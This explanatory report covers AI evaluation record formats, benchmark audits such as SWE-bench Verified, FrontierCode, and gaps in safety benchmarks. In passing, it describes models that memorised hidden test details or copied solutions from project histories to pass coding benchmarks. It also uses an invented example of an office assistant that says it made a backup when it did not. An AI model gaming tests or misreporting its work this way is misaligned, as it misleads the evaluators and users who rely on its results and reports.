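*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for recording evaluation results. Each record is a structured text file about one run of a model. The example below is a real record reproduced in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026).

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Writer, Inc., a third party, using version 0.3.0 of its own harness |
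| Model and access route | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, served with the SGLang software |
| Questions | GPQA Diamond, from a named copy on Hugging Face |
| Score | 0.843 |
| Meaning of the score | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |

The score equals 167 right answers out of 198. The format records what a score means because 0.31 is good on some toxicity tests and poor on a coding test. It also has fields for settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.

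An optional second file records each item's prompt, model output, reference answer and score, plus the tool calls if the model worked as an agent. Each item gets a fingerprint computed from its prompt and reference answer, so researchers can match the same question across sources even if the sources number it differently.

Few people would fill in such files by hand, so converters create them from the logs of HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect AI. Volunteers have written more converters for leaderboards, including those of ARC-AGI and Artificial Analysis. A validator then flags likely duplicates and checks that the required fields are present and contain the right kind of data, but it can't check whether a score is correct.

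The database accepts partial records, because a stricter rule would have kept out most existing results. It also keeps records that contradict each other. Both LLaMA scores count as valid, and each is listed with its harness. If someone submitted a third score without specifying the harness, the validator would issue a warning, and the database would store the record with that field marked as absent.

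Nobody may edit a record once it has been added. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label so earlier research based on it remains reproducible. The maintainers don't decide which of two sound runs is right. This is a sensible rule for an archive, but it means users of the data must work out which record applies.

### What 230,000 results reveal about reporting

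By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. The model count is too high because the database counts different spellings of a name as different models. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear separately among the most tested models, as do two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

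Over 98% of the results don't include the name of the platform that served the model, although the same model can behave differently on different platforms. Temperature is also usually missing. It appears in 23% of results on average across the 31 formats, with each format weighted equally regardless of size.

These gaps mostly reflect what papers report, or what someone extracted from them, because 71% of the results come through alphaXiv, a website for research papers. IBM Research attributes the gaps to the companies that provide the models, which is only partly fair. Some gaps are also legitimate, because a model running on the tester's own computers has no outside platform, and the format has a separate field for local software.

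OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba made 23 of the 24 most tested systems, not counting human test-takers. OpenAI made 11 of them. GPT-4o has the most results, 4,443, and the newest of the 24 is GPT-5, from 2025. The database is therefore more useful for studying how testing works than for choosing between the newest models.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all these evaluations would cost up to about $370,000. They assume 1,000 items per benchmark, each with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output, and add 60% for an AI judge. With an expensive model ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), one evaluation costs $1.60, including the judge. With a very cheap model and no judge, the total is about $4,000.

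The estimate leaves out agents, long reasoning and repeated runs, all of which cost much more. Princeton's 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000. On the other hand, the estimate treats every result as a separate run, although one run can produce several. The true figure could be well above or below $370,000, but even the middle estimate of $221,000 is more than most academic groups could spend on repeating other people's work.

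### Four trial analyses

Batzner and colleagues tried out the database on four problems. The first was the cost of agents. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital assistants, GPT-5.4 solved 45.1% of the tasks with either the Codex or the OpenClaw scaffold, but the whole test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. A third scaffold cost $342 and solved only 36.6%. On CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing scientific results, the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for its predecessor.

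| | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% for $87 | 42.2% for $169 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% for $332 | 51.1% for $412 |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks. If so, Claude Code leads by 16 tasks with Opus 4.5, which is hard to attribute to chance. CORE-Agent leads by only four with Opus 4.1, so the reversal may not be real. Even so, the costs show that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a scaffold.

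The second analysis concerned perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Engineers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If L is the model's total error on the text, then

perplexity = e^(L/N)

where N is the number of tokens in some programs and the number of words in others. For Llama 2 7B, one program's token-based figure is 5.47 and another's word-based figure is 8.79, from the same total error. An engineer who compressed this model, measured 8.79 and compared it with a published 5.47 would wrongly conclude that the compression had done serious harm. The size of the gap depends on how finely a model splits words into tokens. For the older OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29.

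For the third analysis, they reran three small open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with HELM's published outputs. In 39 of the 42 comparisons the items matched, and most scores agreed. The exceptions were more informative:

- On a test of matching product listings, both sides had 1,000 items with the same 1,000 identification numbers, but not one item was the same. A software library had changed the order of its rows, so the same random seed picked different products.
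- On a reasoning test, HELM's official records showed blank answers from one model, Pythia, and a score of zero. The model had in fact answered, but each answer began with a line break, which was also the signal to stop, so the software cut off everything after it.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. Here the models chose their words partly at random, so some disagreement was expected.

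If a model has probability p of earning a point, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is about 92% whether p is 96% or 4%, so high agreement between two runs may only mean that the model nearly always fails.

Comparing average scores would not have revealed any of these causes. Matching items by their ID numbers would have been worse, because the researchers would have compared answers to different questions without noticing. But they could not explain Pythia's blank answers from the shared format alone, and had to go back to HELM's more detailed files.

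In the fourth analysis, Batzner and colleagues fitted the curve based on ability minus difficulty to three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (198 items, 69 models) and Wordle Arena (63 word puzzles, 46 models). The Wordle items came out harder and more varied, which suggests that GPQA Diamond will saturate first. The comparison of difficulty is shaky because they fitted each benchmark separately, whereas Epoch AI uses shared models to link the scales for its index.

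### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, a website built partly on the Every Eval Ever records, presents them in a more readable form. The database itself consists of text files, which are of little use to an official who has ten minutes to assess a claim. Reuel and colleagues designed the website after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 12 people who test models or work on policy.

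First, the site shows what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is for the advanced problems in MATH-500, one version of that benchmark, as run by Artificial Analysis. For each result, the site then flags whether the settings needed to repeat it are known, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it differ. Researchers can see the missing fields by name, while other readers get a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

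The first edition covered 101,955 results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of the basic settings, while outsiders filled in 16.6%.

The EvalEval Coalition's live site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 such combinations, 78% of which leave out at least one setting. The coalition has changed its list of settings, which may explain part of the improvement.

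The first edition had 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these conflicts may not be real. The software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark was right for 98.3% of sampled models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so it may sometimes compare results from different tests. One listed conflict is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", but that name covers models of very different sizes, so the two sources may not have tested the same one. The 5% threshold also doesn't allow for chance, which matters on short tests.

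The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues want, but this figure mainly reflects how many benchmarks an AI system has processed. The system fills in most of the fields from papers and web pages, and it had done so for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with an automatic description had 93% of the fields and the rest had 11%. A benchmark with excellent documentation could therefore still score 11% if the system had not yet processed it.

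The site gives no grades because Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. To protect readers, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* also bars the site from estimating missing scores or merging a developer's result with an outsider's.

### Answers item by item

Most records in Every Eval Ever contain only totals, which can't show where a model fails. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing the result for every item should be the default, because totals hide a benchmark's faults. For example, if the strongest models all fail an item that weak ones solve, the item's answer key is probably wrong, but the totals don't show this.

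Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* collects such data, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks. The data for each benchmark form the table researchers need to fit the curve of ability and difficulty. Where the original testers repeated their runs, researchers could also calculate pass^k for tasks like their own.

Items average only about 11 responses each, and the responses are very unevenly spread. One collection has over 1.1 million questions with ungraded answers from a single model, so it can't be used to compare models or estimate an item's difficulty. IKP, a test of obscure facts, has 1,400 items and 170 systems and records refusals separately from wrong answers, so it is much better suited to mapping what models know.

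Publishing every item also makes contamination more likely. The Canadian AI Safety Institute accepts secrecy for sensitive questions but still advises evaluators to report the exact configuration and likely sources of error. Evaluators could also release scores for each item under a code number while keeping the questions private. Outsiders could then find suspicious items but could not see what was wrong with them.

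### Scoring the benchmarks

A complete record can still come from a bad test. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, rate the tests themselves with a method called BenchRisk. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it, along with 196 precautions.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for lowering it. For instance, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the double-blind pilot, restricts such runs. BenchRisk counts this as a 70% cut in likelihood, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public common-sense test, has no such restriction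 and earns no points for this failure. BenchRisk adds up the points for five qualities and rescales them so that 100 means a benchmark has precautions against every known risk.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 69 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 40 |
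| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 40 |

Longevity is how well a test keeps its value once developers know about it. All benchmarks except the two leaders scored 28 or lower, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. The item-level releases described above would lower a benchmark's longevity score further. McGregor and colleagues accept that a test built for research may be right to publish its questions, but someone deciding whether a product is safe needs a test that developers haven't trained on.

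The ratings are informed opinions. When five of the researchers rated one benchmark separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Some of the researchers had also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first, although another of their benchmarks, the bias test BBQ, scored zero for longevity. In future, benchmark authors will rate their own tests without having to supply evidence. The researchers also tested whether high longevity scores predict slower saturation, but seven benchmarks were too few for a conclusion. BenchRisk is most useful as a checklist of what to ask about a test, and a difference of a few points between two benchmarks means little.

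Stanford's database also contains these ratings, and its copy shows what can go wrong when data move into a common format. Stanford AIMS's *BenchRisk* page describes the 26 benchmarks as AI models. Its seven columns also appear to include each benchmark's average and minimum alongside its scores for the five qualities. If so, the page's ranking counts some scores twice.

### Whether developers will use it

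Every Eval Ever can't recover settings that nobody recorded, and scores copied from a paper carry over any mistakes in it. It best covers tests of single models on text, and only partly supports images, human votes like Arena's, and groups of agents. Evaluation Cards also overrepresents English-language tests and the largest developers' models, so someone choosing a small model for Swahili will find far fewer relevant results.

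More complete records depend on the people who run the tests filling them in, and it is a poor sign that developers left fields blank in those 180 shared cases. Developers already choose which tests to advertise, and publishing full settings would make it easier for rivals to challenge their results. Small companies have more to gain, since a complete record could make an unknown model's scores more believable.

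The project's best chance may be to put its records where people already look. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that posts scores to models' pages on Hugging Face, each with a link to the full record. Before posting, the tool flags any conflict with a score already on the page. Organisations that submit through their own accounts get a verification mark. The tool handles only four benchmarks so far, and a model's developer can hide unwelcome results on its own page, though not in the database. Outside AI research, a proposal at Drupal, a website software project, would base Drupal's format for test results on Every Eval Ever's.

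## How benchmark results shape what researchers work on

A published benchmark result can influence research in at least three ways. Developers may train their models to score higher, researchers may study a failure that the test exposed, and funders or governments may pay to fill a gap. Organisations rarely explain why they chose a project, so it is often hard to show that a benchmark result influenced the choice.

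The clearest case of training towards a score is the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta tuned for Arena's voters. The evidence is usually weaker, as with Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and runs a coding benchmark called FrontierCode. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the new model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 44.2%. The training rewarded successful attempts at coding tasks and subtracted a penalty for their cost.

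Cognition trained SWE-2 for the kind of work its FrontierCode benchmark measures, but this doesn't show that it targeted the benchmark itself. SWE-2 also beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, another coding test, so the gain wasn't limited to FrontierCode.

For the second route, Cognition's researchers cite a METR study, described below, among their reasons for building FrontierCode. The citation shows that they considered METR's result, but Cognition sells a coding agent and had commercial reasons to build a coding test anyway.

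Google DeepMind's contest for new failures is a documented example of the third route, but the prizes pay for test questions, not for research into fixing the failures. Governments also fund evaluation, as NIST's program shows, but it is much harder to show that a particular benchmark result led a government to fund particular research.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding test released in 2023, shows how a benchmark can guide a field and then mislead it. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code. The model passes if hidden tests show that the change fixed the problem and broke nothing else.

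OpenAI used benchmarks such as SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act on their own, which was a factor in its risk ratings. Vague task descriptions and overly specific tests could make models look less capable than they were, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned-up version. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on SWE-bench Verified then became standard in announcements of leading models.

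After large early gains, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

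At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't require. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

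The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter name that the hidden tests required, which it had memorized from the project's release notes.

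Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score. This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some of them. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. The three models had clearly been exposed to some of the material, but the experiment doesn't measure how many points that added.

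The tests also passed bad solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* adds that four developers reviewed 296 changes and that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. METR warns against reading this result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

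The early gains probably reflected better coding, at least on small, well-described problems in Python. The last few points are much harder to interpret. Some of the differences between published scores also came from the scaffold, the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold for *SWE-bench Verified* and raised the token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

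### The first replacement fails

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, and a mostly automated review found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

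A model scored 80.3%, so the roughly 30% of tasks judged broken could not all have been impossible. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

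Both benchmarks took their tasks from past changes to real projects. Developers wrote the tests for those changes to check their own solutions, often after long discussions that the model isn't given. A careful review can remove some of the resulting faults, but every new set of tasks needs the same review.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

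Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including criteria for readability and style. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function. It did this for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but the warning could split in two if someone later changed the function, so the solution failed a blocker.

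The grading avoids some of SWE-bench's faults. If a model uses a different function name, another language model adapts the tests to fit. The evaluated model's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. However, language models also grade code quality, so some scores depend on another model's judgment.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good engineer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a similar piece of code, the agent should fix it in both places.

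| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition compared eight models on both versions of the test. Their scores spanned about 11 points on the old version and 28 on the new one, so the new version separates them better. Cognition's own model fell from third place to sixth. It still beat Kimi K3 by 6.2 points, slightly more than on the old version, so its extra training seems to have taught it more than just the older tasks. The leading models' scores dropped much less, which suggests that they are furthest ahead at inferring unstated requirements or handling larger changes.

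Outsiders can't check the tasks because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI takes its *FrontierCode 1.1* scores from Cognition's leaderboard and labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Cognition ranks low on its own benchmark, which is some reassurance against favouritism, but independent maintainers would have to grade a sample of the solutions to show that the scores match maintainers' real decisions.

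### What developers chose to advertise in 2025

Unusually many developers reported SWE-bench Verified. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

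The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the model announcements analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements alone would often find few tests in common, much as HELM's team found in 2022. The problem is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because more than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025 and developers had little time to adopt them.

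Baack and colleagues class ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as tests of mathematics and three as tests of coding. Factuality, instruction following and performance across languages have one each. Their definition of mathematics is broad and includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions are about chemistry, physics and biology. They do not list consistency over repeated attempts among the abilities these 15 benchmarks test. Agent tasks became more common during the year, while mathematics, coding and general reasoning appeared less often.

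Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of work as an agent. A reader could therefore mistake two scores from the same questions for evidence of different abilities.

Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress more than to allow comparison. Their data support this for announcements, which are a form of marketing. The study excluded the longer technical documents where developers report most safety tests, so a topic missing from its list may still get plenty of attention inside a company. It also can't show whether the research priority or the benchmark used to advertise it came first.

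Companies employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, universities 39.0%, and governments 0.4%, though governments may have paid for some of the academics' work. If companies write more of the tests and also choose which ones to report, abilities that matter little to their customers are likely to get less attention.

A survey in *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers 26 public coding benchmarks that six developers reported between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, each task states the required behaviour in advance and the grading checks whether the model achieved it. None of the benchmarks' public descriptions mentions tasks that require judging whether the requested behaviour is a good idea. A model that builds exactly what a mistaken request specifies would do well on such tests.

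### What safety benchmarks leave unmeasured

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by what they test for.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using prepared tests | 170 |
| New ways of triggering known risks | 33 |
| Problems known from other AI research but rarely treated as safety issues | 5 |
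| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

A typical benchmark in the largest group sends a model a fixed list of prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The group of five includes tests of how a system performs on data unlike its training data. Yu and colleagues also found little work on the misuse of tools or on errors that build up over several steps of reasoning.

The small number in the last row is partly unavoidable, because someone has to think of a failure before writing a fixed test for it. Exploratory testing is better suited to finding unforeseen behaviour, and evaluators who do it may never publish a benchmark. Gaps in the benchmarks' documentation are easier to fix. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks have documentation that clearly identifies which risks they leave out.

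Most of the benchmarks also give little information about how much a failure matters. For 166 of them, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels with research, industry standards or company policies. A model that gives slightly rude answers in 2% of tests can therefore get the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice in 2%.

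The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that test results obtained before a system's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Part of the reason, according to Yu and colleagues, is that a benchmark measures how often a model fails on the chosen prompts, but the risk also depends on how often users send such prompts. They calculate that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk once actual use is included.

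### Choosing what to fix first

A simple way to combine these factors is to multiply the number of uses by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. Suppose a research team has found three weaknesses in an AI office assistant and can work on only one. All the figures are invented.

| Failure | Uses per month | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
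| Miscounts stock in a photo | 10,000 | 5% | $2 | $1,000 |
| Quotes an outdated rule | 1,000 | 2% | $100 | $2,000 |
| Says it made a backup when it didn't | 100 | 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

A team that looked only at failure rates would start with the photos, but ranking the failures by expected cost puts the false backup reports first.

But the measurements are not equally certain. Suppose the team tested the first two tasks 1,000 times each but tested backups only 100 times, with one false report. The 95% confidence interval for the backup failure rate is about 0.2% to 5.4%, so the expected cost is between roughly $900 and $27,000 a month. The range for the outdated rules is much narrower, about $1,300 to $3,100. Backups still look like the best choice, but a few hundred more tests would be an easy way to check before the team spends months on a fix.

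Now suppose nobody knows how often people ask for backups. Each request has an expected cost of 1% of $5,000, or $50. If the other figures are right, the ranking depends on the number of requests:

- With fewer than 20 a month, the backups cost less than $1,000 and come last.
- With between 20 and 40, they come second.
- With more than 40, they come first.

The team only needs a good idea of whether the count is above 40. Benchmarks can't provide this information, and companies that have the usage records rarely publish them in enough detail. Outside researchers who set priorities from a leaderboard therefore have to guess one of the most important numbers.

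The calculation also leaves out how hard each weakness is to fix. For failures that could be catastrophic, a minimum safety standard of the kind Princeton researchers recommend for agents makes more sense than a priority ranking.

### Whether every published target gets gamed

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once people compete to improve it. On this view, if a map of failures were published, developers would fix the listed examples but not the underlying weakness. Even honest competition can push models in a bad direction, as it does when tests reward guessing.

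*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges that researchers can end up building models around a test's quirks, but also treats competition on shared tests as what drives the field's progress. SWE-bench Verified fits both descriptions. It was useful while most failures reflected real weaknesses in the models, but became misleading once faulty tasks and remembered solutions made up much of what was left.

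Replacing the questions regularly makes memorized answers useless. Developers can still train on similar questions, which may not be a problem if the skill carries over to real work. But scores from different editions are no longer comparable. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell nine points between the two versions of FrontierCode, although the model had not changed. To keep a continuous record, evaluators have to rerun older models on each new edition.

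Using several measures makes it harder to raise every score with one trick. This works best when readers see the measures separately, because developers can tune a model for a combined score as easily as for any other. FrontierCode's blockers offer some protection within a single score, because a model can't make up for a broken program with tidy code.

Evaluators can also announce a test's retirement date when they launch it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores when the test was 18 months old, while other developers were still using it to advertise models. Setting the date in advance would remove the suspicion that a developer dropped a test because its results were poor. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers may stop reporting a score because of cost or marketing as well as saturation.

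That study also shows that buyers lose a way to compare models when a test falls out of use. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best, so buyers can't compare them with Indian models on those tests. An independent platform could keep running an old test for smaller models after it has become too easy for the leading ones.

A fixed retirement date may still come too late, as the eight-month climb in SWE-Bench Pro scores suggests, or it may remove a test that still works. Evaluators would have a better reason to retire a test if they regularly audited the questions that the best models fail. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with such questions. Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro also found tasks that let incomplete fixes pass, so evaluators should check some of the questions that models get right too. AI agents can now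 do part of this work, which makes regular audits more practical.
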